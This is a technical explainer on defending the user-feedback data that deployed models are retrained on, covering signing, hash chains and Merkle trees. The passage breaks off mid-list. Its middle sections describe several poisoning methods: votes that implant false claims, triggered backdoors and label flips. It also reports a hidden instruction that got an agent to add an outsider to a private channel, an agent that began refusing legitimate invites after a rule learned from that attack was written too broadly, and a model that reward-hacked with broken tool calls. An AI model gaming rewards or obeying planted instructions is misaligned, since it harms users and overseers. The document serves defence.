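# Protecting feedback data used for continual model improvement: integrity checks, poisoning detection and human review

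## How deployed models learn from feedback

Many AI models continue to learn after their release. The developer records what people do and say while using the product, retrains the model on those records, releases the new version to the same people and repeats the process. Meta does this with chat characters, Tencent with code completion and the shopping site Taobao with search suggestions. This adapts the model to its users, but it also gives anyone who can send feedback or access the stored records some influence over what the next version does. The controls that limit this influence apply at different steps between a user's click and a new set of weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour), so this section describes those steps first.

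Each stored feedback record contains the prompt, the model's response, the user's signal, and data about who gave the signal and when. The contributor is the source of the record, which may be an account, person, paid annotator or automated client. A training cycle is one round of collecting feedback, updating the model, testing it and deploying it. Each cycle produces a checkpoint, a saved version of the weights that the developer can test, deploy or restore.

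### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a deliberate rating or correction, such as a thumbs-down. Implicit feedback is what the developer infers from behaviour, such as a user keeping an edit. Products often collect both. GitHub announced in March 2026 that from 24 April it would train on the interactions of individual users of Copilot, its coding assistant, unless they opted out. The data it may collect includes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the suggestions a user accepted or modified, the code around the cursor, and how the user moves through files.

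Neither kind measures quality directly. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes five user signals that Meta tried for its chat characters: whether the user continues the conversation within ten minutes, a "love" reaction, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, and written comments. The team found such signals noisy even after heavy filtering. They used only two, continuation and the thumbs-up, to help select training examples, and took their main reward from trained annotators.

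Feedback can teach a model the wrong thing even without an attacker, for example when users are polite about failed work. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) retrained small language models every night on attempts that a separate model had approved after reading the user's reaction. In one experiment, the simulated customer could not see whether the agent had done the job. The separate model read the customer's reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it approved were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent.

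### One training cycle

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, has the fastest feedback loop that a developer has described in detail. Its Composer model is an agent that takes a request, edits files and runs commands. A smaller model, Tab, predicts the user's next edit. Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company, and Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, reported in December that the product had been renamed Grok Build. The accounts of the feedback loop predate the new name and call the product Cursor.

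*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor uses feedback to update its Composer model through reinforcement learning (RL), which adjusts a model to earn a higher numerical reward. A full cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several checkpoints in a day.

Feedback collection starts in the software on the user's machine, which turns actions into signals. Cursor has not published its code for this, but RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a small equivalent for another coding assistant. When the user presses the Tab key to take a suggestion, the plug-in reports "accepted". It reports a rejection when the user edits something else or ten seconds pass, even if the user was only distracted.

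The system then stores the feedback. Each Composer cycle collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from use of the current checkpoint. The longer a record stays in storage, the more updates it can influence. Kongsilp's system replays its 150 most recent training examples every night, so older examples lose influence as new ones replace them.

Then the developer's code converts the logs into a training signal. Cursor has disclosed little about this step. In *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a spring 2026 interview by Sequoia Capital, Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, would not describe the reward. Tencent has disclosed more. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that ignores ratings and learns from the code that the user finally left in place. The system records the text before and after the cursor at each request. Once the user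 moves to another file or changes that surrounding text, the system treats whatever is now between the two parts as the right answer. A language model trims it to the piece the user needed at the time of the request. Further checks filter out broken syntax, passwords written into the code and malicious patterns, and the system gives less weight to very unusual edits. Over five months in production, while the engineers refined these steps, the share of suggestions that users accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

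Much of the feedback from users is rewritten or discarded before it reaches the model. Tencent's main training set held 50,000 examples, from a product that handled roughly 2.7 million requests a day. Whoever controls the code that converts feedback into training data can decide which few records are used.

The training job then updates all the weights and saves a new checkpoint. Cursor checks it for significant regressions using its evaluation suites, including its own CursorBench, and deploys it if the results are good. To measure the benefit, the company ran A/B tests, giving some users the new version and others the old one and comparing the results. For Composer 1.5, edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delay fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give neither sample sizes nor error margins, so the first two figures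 are best read as small gains of uncertain precision.

Tab had a shorter update cycle. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain reported that it took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect enough data for the next update, with a model that handled over 400 million requests a day. In the interview, Cassano mentioned a new version every few hours. He wanted to shorten the interval for now but expected to lengthen it later, because an agent that works for hours gets feedback only when the user returns. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, covers new methods for simulated tasks but gives no new figures for learning from live use. In July, Cursor said that Grok 4.5, trained jointly with SpaceX's AI division, had learned from trillions of tokens of Cursor data, but this doesn't show how quickly such records are used in training.

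Most feedback loops are slower. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a model that suggests searches on Taobao's homepage and is updated daily by reinforcement learning, using clicks in the reward. Meta deployed eight versions of its character model between August 2024 and April 2025 and tested each in a seven-day A/B test. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month for Copilot's next-edit suggestions but shipped only three major updates in 2025 after the first release. Over one summer, nearly thirty candidates failed to beat the model already in use.

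### From a rating to a change in the weights

Developers have several ways to turn feedback into an update, and they differ in how directly a single record acts on the model.

The oldest method in common use is to train a reward model, which learns to score responses as people would. Nie and colleagues train theirs on pairs of responses in which an annotator preferred one to the other. Training minimises −log σ(*r*(preferred) − *r*(rejected)), where *r* is the score and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. This quantity shrinks as the preferred response's score rises relative to the rejected one's. The chat model is then trained to produce responses that score highly. The reward model also scores responses that no person has rated, so its errors spread beyond the rated examples. For example, it scored Meta's twelfth version of the chat model above the previous version in 70.7% of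 comparisons on user traffic, well above the usual range, but in the A/B test one of the two engagement measures fell by 2.9% and the other barely changed.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chat model directly on the same kind of pair, without the scorer. It makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the model as a reference. Meta uses it as a small patch for urgent safety and style fixes.

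Pairs are scarce in ordinary use, where a user sees one response and clicks one thumb. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) learns from such single votes. Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, write its loss as

1 − σ(*f* β (*r* − *z*)),

averaged over the records. Here *f* is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. The term *r* is now the logarithm of how much more probable the response is under the model in training than under the frozen reference, *z* measures how far the model has drifted from the reference overall, and β is a constant that balances fitting the votes against staying close to the reference. A thumbs-up lowers the loss when the model makes that response more probable, and a thumbs-down when it makes the response less so. The vote acts on the text of one particular response, with no scorer in between.

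Reinforcement learning on behavioural signals also does not need ratings. For Tab, Jackson and colleagues give a simplified example in which the reward is 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25. The model therefore maximises its expected reward by showing a suggestion only when acceptance is at least 25% likely. The real reward is more complicated. The new Tab model trained on it made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

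The threshold in this example is also sensitive to one constant. Changing that constant from −0.25 to −0.05 would lower the threshold from 25% to about 6%, which would give every user many bad suggestions even though every feedback record is genuine.

### What fresh data buys

Cursor deploys so often because its method needs on-policy data, meaning data produced by the model being trained. The algorithm uses samples of the model's current behaviour to estimate how a small change in the weights would alter the average reward. After an update, the existing records show what the previous version did, and Cursor can get new ones only by deploying the new checkpoint. Jackson and colleagues add that older data raises the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it still helps.

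Live use also provides less feedback per task than simulation, where a developer can run the model on the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the attempts. A real user's request gives only one attempt to learn from. Composer's loop compensates with large batches, but it can only refine a model that is already good, because people will not use a bad one long enough to correct it.

Any check that delays feedback records also makes them older, so it matters how long the data stays useful. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a model with 8 billion parameters (individual weights) that learned to withstand adversarial users. Each recorded attempt stayed available for up to 1, 5, 25 or 50 updates. With one standard algorithm, results improved as the limit rose to 25, but training broke down at 50. Another algorithm tolerated 50. Cursor takes much larger steps per update,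 so these numbers do not carry over to its five-hour cycle, but they suggest that a batch can still be useful after a newer checkpoint exists.

### Where the data can change

The path has five points where someone can alter what the model will learn. The access required differs greatly between them, and a control at one point may not detect changes made at another.

| Point | What someone there can change | Access needed | Where a control can sit |
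|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor | Prompts, ratings, edits kept or undone | An ordinary account | Limits per account; anomaly detection on incoming records |
| Client software | The signal it reports, such as "accepted" for a suggestion nobody took | The user's own device, or the software's release process | A server check that each signal matches a response the service sent |
| Storage | Records already collected: edits, deletions, insertions | Write access to the database | Integrity checks between capture and training |
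| Conversion code | Filters, labels and reward values | The code repository or data pipeline | Code review; scoring of the converted records |
| Training job | The data mix, the settings, the checkpoint file | The training cluster | Logs that tie a checkpoint to its data; tests and human approval before deployment |

The attack in the first row needs no break-in, which makes it the hardest to prevent. A signature on a record can show that nobody changed the rating after capture, but not that the rating was honest. Some limits already in place for other reasons would also help. Meta allows no single character more than 3% of the conversations it selects for training, to keep the data balanced, and this cap would also weaken an attempt to flood the data through one character.

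Training can also go wrong without an attacker. Jackson and colleagues warn that the model itself may learn to exploit "each seam in the stack" for reward, and Hilel and colleagues mention OpenAI's disclosure that user feedback helped make one of its models sycophantic. Pre-deployment tests have to catch these failures as well as attacks.

### Two measures and an invented example

Poisoned feedback is feedback that someone supplied or altered to make the trained model behave as they want. Any detector for it will also flag some clean records. The false positive rate is the share of clean records that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged records that are poisoned. When poisoned records are rare, a detector can have a low false positive rate and still have low precision.

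In a hypothetical example, an assistant runs on a five-hour training cycle. In one cycle, its users give 100,000 honest ratings, 90,000 positive and 10,000 negative. An attacker adds 200 positive ratings, all on responses about one topic, so about 0.2% of the cycle's 100,200 records are poisoned.

Suppose a dataset contains 200 poisoned ratings and 100,000 clean ones. A detector that catches every poisoned rating but has a false positive rate of 1% will also flag 1,000 clean ones. Its precision is then 200 out of 1,200, or about 17%, so a reviewer will find five clean ratings for every poisoned one. The false positive rate would have to fall to 0.2% for half of the flags to be right.

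## What makes feedback poisoned

Each of the attacker's 200 ratings in that example is an ordinary thumbs-up, but it is poisoned because the attacker gave it to change what the next checkpoint does. The ratings would be poisoned even if the attack failed. Researchers measure how well an attack works by its attack success rate, the share of test prompts on which the trained model shows the behaviour the attacker wanted. Honest feedback is not poisoned, though it can do more harm than a successful attack. Developers cannot observe why someone gave a rating, so they have to infer it from patterns in the records or from the records' effect on the model.

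Four other problems can mislead training without any attacker.

| Problem | Example | Why it is not poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | A user presses the wrong thumb | The user did not mean to steer the model |
| Honest minority opinion | Radiologists reject a wording that most users like | The ratings report what the contributors think |
| Drift | Approval falls because users start to bring harder questions | The data follows an honest change in users, tasks or the model |
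| Reward hacking | The model earns reward by avoiding a task it should attempt | The records are genuine, and the flaw lies in the reward |

Random errors do little harm because they mostly cancel. If 200 people vote thumbs up or thumbs down at random, one side typically leads by about 14 votes, the square root of 200. An attacker's 200 votes all go the same way, but so do the radiologists' votes. A filter can use consistency to separate an attack from noise, but not from real disagreement, so a filter that removes consistent dissent will also remove some minority users' feedback.

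Reward hacking is the problem most similar to poisoning. In both, the model learns a pattern that earns reward without serving the user. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes poisoning as a shortcut of this kind that an adversary adds on purpose.

### Three routes into the training data

An attacker can alter stored records, inject new ones, or use the product as any customer does.

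The simplest alteration is a label flip, which swaps the preferred and rejected responses in a stored pair. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) point out in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* that this method limits the attacker to existing comparisons.

Injection gives the attacker more freedom, because they write the whole record, including the response. Baumgärtner and colleagues added 2,000 pairs to a public dataset of about 44,000. In 1,500 of them, the preferred response mentioned a chosen company or group, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, with the sentiment the attacker wanted, positive or negative. In the other 500, the rejected response mentioned it with the opposite sentiment. In 88% of comparisons, the resulting reward model preferred a response with the wanted mention to the one people had originally chosen. A clean reward model did so in 22%. They then trained a chat model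 using the poisoned reward model. In most of their tests, a single round of this training at least doubled the frequency of the wanted mentions, and further rounds usually raised it more, without any new poisoned data. In a product that trains in cycles, the effect of an attack on the reward model could therefore keep growing after the attacker has stopped.

Poisoning through ordinary use looks much weaker. A customer who can only vote on responses does not write them, so it seems they can at worst encourage something the model already says.

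### How votes can implant a false claim

An attacker can get around this limit by first getting the model to state a false claim. A vote under KTO changes the probability of the whole response, including any claim in it. In the attack that Hilel and colleagues tested, the user's prompt gives the model a true statement and a false one and asks it to repeat one at random. The user gives a thumbs-up when the model repeats the false statement and a thumbs-down when it repeats the true one.

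The attack needs a prompt that produces the false statement only some of the time, because training cannot raise a probability that is already close to one. Suppose the model has only the two answers and gives the false one with probability *p*. An approving vote pushes the model towards the false answer with a strength proportional to 1 − *p*, but the attacker can cast this vote only when that answer appears, which happens a fraction *p* of the time. The expected push is therefore proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is one half. Real models came fairly close to this, with GPT-5 giving the false statement in 43% of trials, Qwen 2.5-7B in 47% and Zephyr-7B in 68%.

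What the model learns from the attacker's feedback must also carry over to its answers when other people ask a normal question. It carries over better when the attacker's prompt resembles that question, so in a stronger version of the attack, the attacker adds the question to the end of the prompt.

In their main experiment, Hilel and colleagues used KTO to train Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 records. Of these, 200 came from the simulated attacker and the rest from a public preference dataset that stood in for ordinary users. The attack promoted an invented animal. To measure its effect, the researchers gave the model a true and a false statement about the animal and asked which was correct. The model chose the false one 5% of the time before the attack, 51% after the basic attack and 65% after the version with the added question. When the researchers instead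 wrote false answers directly into the training data, as someone with database access could, the figure was 97%.

A model that guessed would choose the false statement half the time, so the 51% shows only that the model had stopped rejecting the claim. The 65% is better evidence that the model had come to favour the claim. Scores on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge, stayed at around 60%, so a developer who checked the new checkpoint only on general benchmarks would have released it.

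False financial news worked better, raising the share of false choices from 34% to 80.7%, although the model was unreliable on such questions even before the poisoning. The effect was already statistically significant with 100 poisoned records. When 10,000 clean records were added, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time.

The attack was much less effective on open questions. When the researchers asked about the animal or the news, the model gave its usual answer, even after training on up to 5,000 records with up to 40% of them poisoned. False content appeared in 16% of answers only after training on 10,000 records, half of them poisoned. The exception was insecure code. After only 200 poisoned records, the model switched off a standard security check in 60% of its solutions to open coding tasks. Hilel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a habit the model already has is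 easier than overwriting what it knows. If so, coding assistants are more exposed than the results on invented facts imply, since bad habits are common in the code they learned from.

The newest version of the paper repeats the invented-animal attack with DPO. The false claim appeared in 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open ones. Hilel and colleagues call this comparable to KTO, but it is far below KTO's 51% or 65%, so it shows at most that the attack has some effect under DPO. DPO also needs pairs of responses, which are scarce in ordinary use.

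The experiment also favored the attacker because the researchers built the feedback logs themselves and every poisoned vote reached training. If a service kept one record in fifty at random, an attacker would need about 5,000 votes for 100 of them to reach training. The study covers only small open models and a handful of claims, and commercial systems may have safeguards that the researchers could not test.

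### How much poison an attack needs

Most other studies of how much poisoned data an attack needs give the attacker write access to the dataset and use a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger such as a fixed phrase. Their percentages therefore don't estimate how much poisoned data an ordinary user would need.

The best-known comparison comes from Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* They took 42,537 preference pairs about harmless behaviour, added a trigger to some of the prompts and flipped the labels on those pairs, so that the model would become harmful whenever the trigger appeared. With DPO, poisoning 0.5% of the pairs, about 212, was enough. For proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the chat model against a separate reward model, they cite earlier work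 by Rando and Tramèr, which found that the attack required poisoning at least 4% of the data.

Much of the apparent eightfold gap in fragility between DPO and PPO comes from how the attacker chose the pairs. Pathmanathan and colleagues first trained a clean model on the whole dataset, then flipped the pairs on which it most strongly favoured the preferred response. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the poisoned models' answers from 1 to 5. For Llama 2 7B, after five passes through the data, flipping 0.5% of pairs chosen this way gave a rating of 3.42. With randomly chosen pairs, the rating was 2.26 at 0.5%, no higher than at 0.1%, and it took 4% to reach 3.43, about the same share as PPO needed. DPO's particular weakness is that careful selection makes the attack more effective, whereas Rando and Tramèr found that a similar selection did not help against PPO.

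An outsider would struggle to select pairs like this, because doing so requires the stored dataset and a model trained on it, and the best pairs differ between models. The top 0.5% of pairs for Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B overlapped by 22%, and Llama 2 7B shared almost none with either. The trigger mattered even more. Without one, the attacker had to poison 25% of the data to get the same effect as poisoning 50% at random, which Pathmanathan and colleagues consider impractical. Making a model harmful in general is evidently much harder than changing its answer about one animal.

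Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *POISONBENCH*, measured how the effect grows with the dose. They used DPO and rewrote preferred responses to mention a target such as Tesla whenever a trigger was present. As they raised the poisoned share *r* from 0.01% to 5%, the logarithm of the target's frequency *f* rose roughly in a straight line. For Llama 3 8B and Tesla, the fit was

log *f* = 143.37*r* − 7.41.

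With natural logarithms, each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about four. The formula gives a frequency of 0.07% at a dose of 0.1%, 4.5% at a dose of 3% and 79% at a dose of 5%. For this target, it therefore predicts almost no change at small doses and a steep rise at larger ones, although Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially alter a model. Across the six combinations of model and target that they report, the formula explained between 71% and 99% of the variation. In the worst case, the line predicts a frequency above 100% at a dose of 3%.

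The dose alone does not reliably predict whether an attack will succeed. At the same 3% dose, the attack's average success rate across four targets ranged from under 1% to 82%, depending on the model. Larger models were safer in some families and more vulnerable in others. Changing only the trigger, from a natural question to a word that did not fit the conversation, raised the success rate on Llama 3 8B from 6% to 97%. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can rework any existing label-flipping attack to need fewer flips for the same effect. Developers therefore cannot assume that doses below a published percentage are safe.

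### Whether the count or the percentage matters

As a product grows, its feedback becomes harder to poison if an attacker needs a fixed share of the records, but not if a fixed number is enough. In a service that collects a million ratings per cycle, an attacker who needs 1% must supply about 10,000, compared with 200 if that number is enough at any scale.

Hilel and colleagues argue that the number of poisoned records matters rather than their percentage, based on their experiment with 100 poisoned records and 10,000 clean ones. They also cite a 2025 paper by Souly and colleagues, whose title states that poisoning requires a near-constant number of samples. PoisonBench cannot separate the two explanations, because Fu and colleagues varied only the poisoned share of a fixed dataset, so the number and the percentage rose together.

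The case for the percentage is theoretical. According to Yang and colleagues, Nika and colleagues showed in 2025 that an attacker who injects preference pairs needs a number that grows in proportion to the dataset. Yang and colleagues derive a related bound for label flips in a simplified version of DPO, where the model's preferences depend linearly on a fixed set of features. The attacker wants training to settle on a particular target model. At that target, the clean data pulls the weights away with a combined force *g*. Each flipped label can cancel a force of at most 2β, where β is the same kind of balancing constant as in KTO, so the attacker needs at least ‖*g*‖/2β flips.

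This bound suggests how both sides could be right. The force *g* adds up the pull of all the clean records. If new clean records contradict what the attacker wants, *g* grows with the dataset, and the attacker needs more poisoned records. If they concern other subjects, they barely change *g*, and a fixed number of poisoned records stays about as effective. Hilel and colleagues explain their result similarly, saying that most honest feedback is unrelated to the attacker's topic and so does not cancel the attack. However, they diluted the poison only with general conversations, never with honest ratings on the same topic. An attacker should therefore need the fewest poisoned records when targeting subjects that few other people ask about.

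How the developer runs the training may also matter. Hilel and colleagues updated the model once for every 33 records, so adding clean records meant more updates, and the poisoned records kept roughly the same total influence. A developer who averages a whole cycle of feedback into a few large updates would probably dilute the poisoned records more. The 200 poisoned ratings in the invented example are twice the number that worked in this experiment, but 0.2% of the data instead of about 1%, and the experiment does not show whether they would succeed.

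### Poison spread over several stages

Developers train a model in stages, and each stage may use different data. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines attacks that poison the data for more than one stage. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Its data included 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. The researchers replaced some of these refusals with harmful answers and added a trigger phrase to the prompts. In the second stage, they trained the model on preferences and flipped some of the preference labels for prompts that contained the trigger.

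On a model with 1.7 billion parameters, when only the refusals were poisoned, clean DPO training cut the attack's success rate to zero, even with 4% of them poisoned. Poisoning only the preference pairs, at 1.5%, gave a success rate of 92.8%. Poisoning both 0.5% of the refusals (about 23 examples) and 1% of the preference pairs raised it to 100%. The split had to favour the later DPO stage, since poisoning 2% of the refusals and 0.5% of the pairs gave only 60.8%.

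The two attacks interacted more strongly under PPO. Poisoning either the fine-tuning data or 5% of the reward model's data had almost no effect on its own after PPO training. Together they produced a working backdoor in the larger models, but never in the smallest one. Sanderson and colleagues call this the "single-attacker illusion" because each attack looks negligible when tested alone. The name fits the PPO results better than the DPO results, where poisoning the preference data alone succeeded in over nine cases out of ten.

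Clean training hid the first backdoor without necessarily erasing it. This is worrying for a product that trains in cycles, because a checkpoint can pass its tests while still carrying a backdoor that a later batch of poison can revive. Clean training did sometimes give lasting protection, however. The backdoor did not come back when the researchers put a clean DPO stage between the poisoned fine-tuning and the poisoned PPO. They ran each kind of stage only once, with triggers and direct access to the data, so it is uncertain how poison would build up over dozens of cycles of ordinary feedback.

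### Attacks on live systems

The attacks on language models described so far were all experiments, but attackers have also targeted the training feedback of a live product. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an overview based on Google's work against abuse, reports that advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by marking huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not give the number of false reports or say whether any attempt shifted the filter. The attempts show that organised groups will put sustained effort into poisoning through ordinary use when they can make money from it.

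The spammers had an advantage over a chatbot user, because they wrote the emails as well as the labels. Some products that learn from language model users give attackers the same advantage. Tencent's completion system treats the code a programmer leaves in place as the right answer, so an attacker can write the training target directly, without waiting for the model to produce it. Judging by the gap between 65% and 97% in the experiment on the invented animal, this kind of feedback could be considerably more dangerous than votes.

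Bursztein also describes attacks that use feedback to hurt someone else. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to push down CNN's app in Google's and Apple's app stores. The ratings affected a ranking and not necessarily a trained model, but they show how easily people can coordinate false feedback without technical skill.

### Hard cases

Poisoning is harder to define when a group of users sincerely wants the model to change. Suppose Welsh speakers organise to give a thumbs-down to every clumsy Welsh answer. They are trying to influence the next version, which sounds like poisoning. Sanderson and colleagues note that research on such campaigns, called algorithmic collective action, is mathematically related to research on data poisoning, since in both cases people shape data to steer an algorithm.

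A useful test is whether the contributors would have given the same feedback if it could not affect later versions. The Welsh speakers would still think the answers clumsy. The campaign changes how many of them vote but not what they say, so their feedback is honest, though no longer a fair sample of all users. The developer can give it less weight without treating anyone as an attacker. The 4chan ratings probably fail the test, because the users seem to have cared about the network and not the app. A campaign in which one person voted from 500 accounts would also fail, because 499 of the apparent voters would not be real people.

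Cursor's two published cases of reward hacking both originated inside its own system. The training code originally discarded every example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. On a task the model would probably fail, a real attempt received a penalty on average and a broken call received none, so training moved the model towards broken calls. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting such calls as failures. In the other case, part of the reward depended on the model's edits, and the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor noticed the fall in editing through its monitoring and changed the reward.

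Neither case was poisoning, because nobody intended the result. Every record was authentic, so integrity checks would have found no problem, and removing suspicious users would not have helped. Yet if an employee had deliberately written the faulty filter, the records and the model's behaviour would have looked the same. A developer who sees only the outcome should examine the conversion code as well as the contributors.

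A case from November 2026 is harder still, because an accurate record of a real attack did the damage. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (Noor and Jiang, 2026) studied SED, a defence that protects AI agents by learning from attacks. A language model judges each episode, and if it finds harm, another step writes a security rule for future use. In a simulated Slack workspace, the researchers hid an instruction in content the agent would read, telling it to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent obeyed, and SED correctly recorded an attack. But the rule it wrote was often too broad and treated adding people as suspicious in itself.

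Before the attack, the agent completed all 50 legitimate requests to add or invite people. After one poisoned episode, it completed 18. It still handled unrelated tasks normally and blocked the original attack in all 60 trials, so it would have passed a security test. With normal use, its success rate on the legitimate requests recovered only to about 60–65%.

The episode counts as poisoned if the attacker staged it to make the agent refuse legitimate requests, but not if they only wanted to get into the private channel, even though the record and the resulting rule would be identical. Restrictive rules could also arise without an attacker, because SED's judge sometimes mistook legitimate actions, such as adding a colleague, for harm. Noor and Jiang did not measure how often this happened.

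The study is limited to one defence and mainly one kind of request, and SED stores written rules instead of changing a model's weights. The attack also works only if the agent follows the hidden instruction, and three of the five models tested did not. One of the remedies does not depend on knowing anyone's intentions. Before SED stores a new rule, an automatic check tries it on legitimate requests and sends it back for narrowing if it blocks them. In a separate set of runs with the same agent, the check raised the share of legitimate requests completed after poisoning from 52% to 88%. With a different agent model, the share rose from 44% to 60%.

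## Integrity and provenance of feedback records

The experiment on the invented animal showed that an attacker who can edit the feedback database can do more damage than one who can only vote. Integrity checks can expose such edits, and provenance shows where each record came from.

Integrity means that nobody has changed, removed or inserted a record without authorisation since its capture. Provenance is the documented history of where a record came from and what steps it has passed through since. Suppose a developer buys a file of 10,000 old ratings and confirms that it matches, bit for bit, what the seller compiled. If nobody knows who gave the ratings or which model wrote the responses, the file has integrity without provenance. A developer's own database might instead identify the account, session and model version behind every rating. If an employee secretly deletes 3,000 thumbs-downs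 from it, the remaining records still have complete and accurate provenance, but the collection has lost its integrity.

*Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) argues that in regulated uses of AI, a history of the data is of little use without a cryptographic guarantee that nobody has rewritten it.

### Hashes, signatures and chains

A cryptographic hash function turns any piece of data into a short number of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. A developer can therefore tell whether a record has changed by hashing it at capture and again before training, then comparing the two hashes.

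The stored hash needs protection too, because someone who can edit a record can also replace its hash. To protect it, the signer uses a private key to compute a digital signature from the hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An employee who can write to the database but lacks the private key cannot produce a valid signature for an altered record.

Signatures on individual records do not reveal deletions. If the employee removes the 3,000 thumbs-downs together with their signatures, everything left in the database still passes the check. A hash chain makes such gaps visible by linking each entry to the one before. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) uses this chain for a log of training steps:

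*h*ₜ = SHA-256(*h*ₜ₋₁ ‖ entryₜ),

where ‖ joins two pieces of data. Each value depends on every earlier entry, so a deletion, insertion or change alters all the values after it. The drawback is the work of checking. To confirm that one old entry belongs to the chain, an auditor needs every entry that came later.

### A Merkle tree with eight records

A Merkle tree gives the same protection with much shorter proofs. To build one from eight feedback records, a system hashes each record, giving h1 to h8. It then joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair, so that h1 and h2 produce h12, and repeats this until one hash, the root, is left. The tree contains 15 hashes, and flipping the rating in record 6 changes four of them.

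| Level | Hashes | Changed by the edit to record 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Records | h1, h2, h3, h4, h5, h6, h7, h8 | h6 |
| Pairs | h12, h34, h56, h78 | h56 |
| Groups of four | h1234, h5678 | h5678 |
| Root | h12345678 | h12345678 |

Proving that record 6 is in the log takes three hashes: h5, h78 and h1234. The auditor hashes record 6, then hashes the result with h5 to get h56, h56 with h78 to get h5678, and h5678 with h1234 to get the root. If this root matches the one the auditor already trusts, the record is in the log and nobody has changed it.

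Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A proof for a log of 100,000 records needs at most 17 hashes, because 2¹⁷ (131,072) is the first power of two above 100,000. With 32 bytes per hash, the proof is at most 544 bytes.

Merkle trees date from the 1980s, and Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, later applied them at Internet scale (*Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments*, 2026). In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling specify adding one prefix to records and another to internal nodes before hashing, so that nobody can pass off a node as a record.

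A consistency proof shows that a log still contains everything an earlier version did, in the same order. If the developer published the root h1234 after record 4, one more hash, h5678, is enough to show that the eight-record log extends the old one. For a log of 200,000 records, the proof needs at most 19 hashes.

### Publishing the root

An insider who controls the whole log can still change a record, rebuild the hash tree and present the new root as the original. The rebuilt log will be internally consistent. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) describes this weakness in ordinary training logs, which someone can edit or regenerate after training without leaving evidence. The remedy is to publish each root where the insider cannot alter it, while the bulky records stay in the developer's storage.

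Ali and Cassioli (2026), in *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity*, publish their Merkle roots on a public blockchain. They chose it over a signed log, such as those of Certificate Transparency, because users don't have to trust an operator, although each entry costs a fee. That concern is justified, since Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest operator can show different versions of a log to different people. A developer with only a few roots a day can more simply send each one to several outside parties, such as an auditor and a large customer, who can compare what they received.

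In tests on small synthetic datasets and models, Ali and Cassioli's system detected every change. They point out that this follows from the design, so the result confirms that the code works but is little evidence of security. The system's precision in locating changes is more interesting. A hash of a whole file shows only that something in it differs, while a conventional tree over a table narrows the change down to a row, and theirs to a single cell. This precision matters most after a model has learned from the data. If someone flipped the labels in rows 412 and 890, a small retraining may be enough, while thousands of flipped labels warrant a full investigation.

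Locating an alteration requires an authentic copy of the data to compare with. Without one, the developer knows that something has changed but not what. The cell-level method works only on tables. Ali and Cassioli hash JSON Lines files one whole line at a time. This format suits logs because it puts one record on each line, so a developer who hashed feedback this way could still identify the altered record.

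A log reveals changes only if somebody checks it. Website owners have a reason to search certificate logs for certificates they did not request, but few users would check whether a developer had stored their thumbs-up correctly. The training job can check the log instead. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) proposes a pipeline in which each stage signs its output before the next stage reads it. The training program recomputes the root before loading any data and stops if the result does not match the recorded root.

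### Tying a rating to a response

A log protects whatever the developer puts into it, so the developer must decide what to capture with each rating. At a minimum, the record should tie the rating to the exact response, the session and the account. A simple design needs four steps:

1. When the server sends a response, it stores the prompt, the full text of the response and the checkpoint that produced it, under a random response ID.
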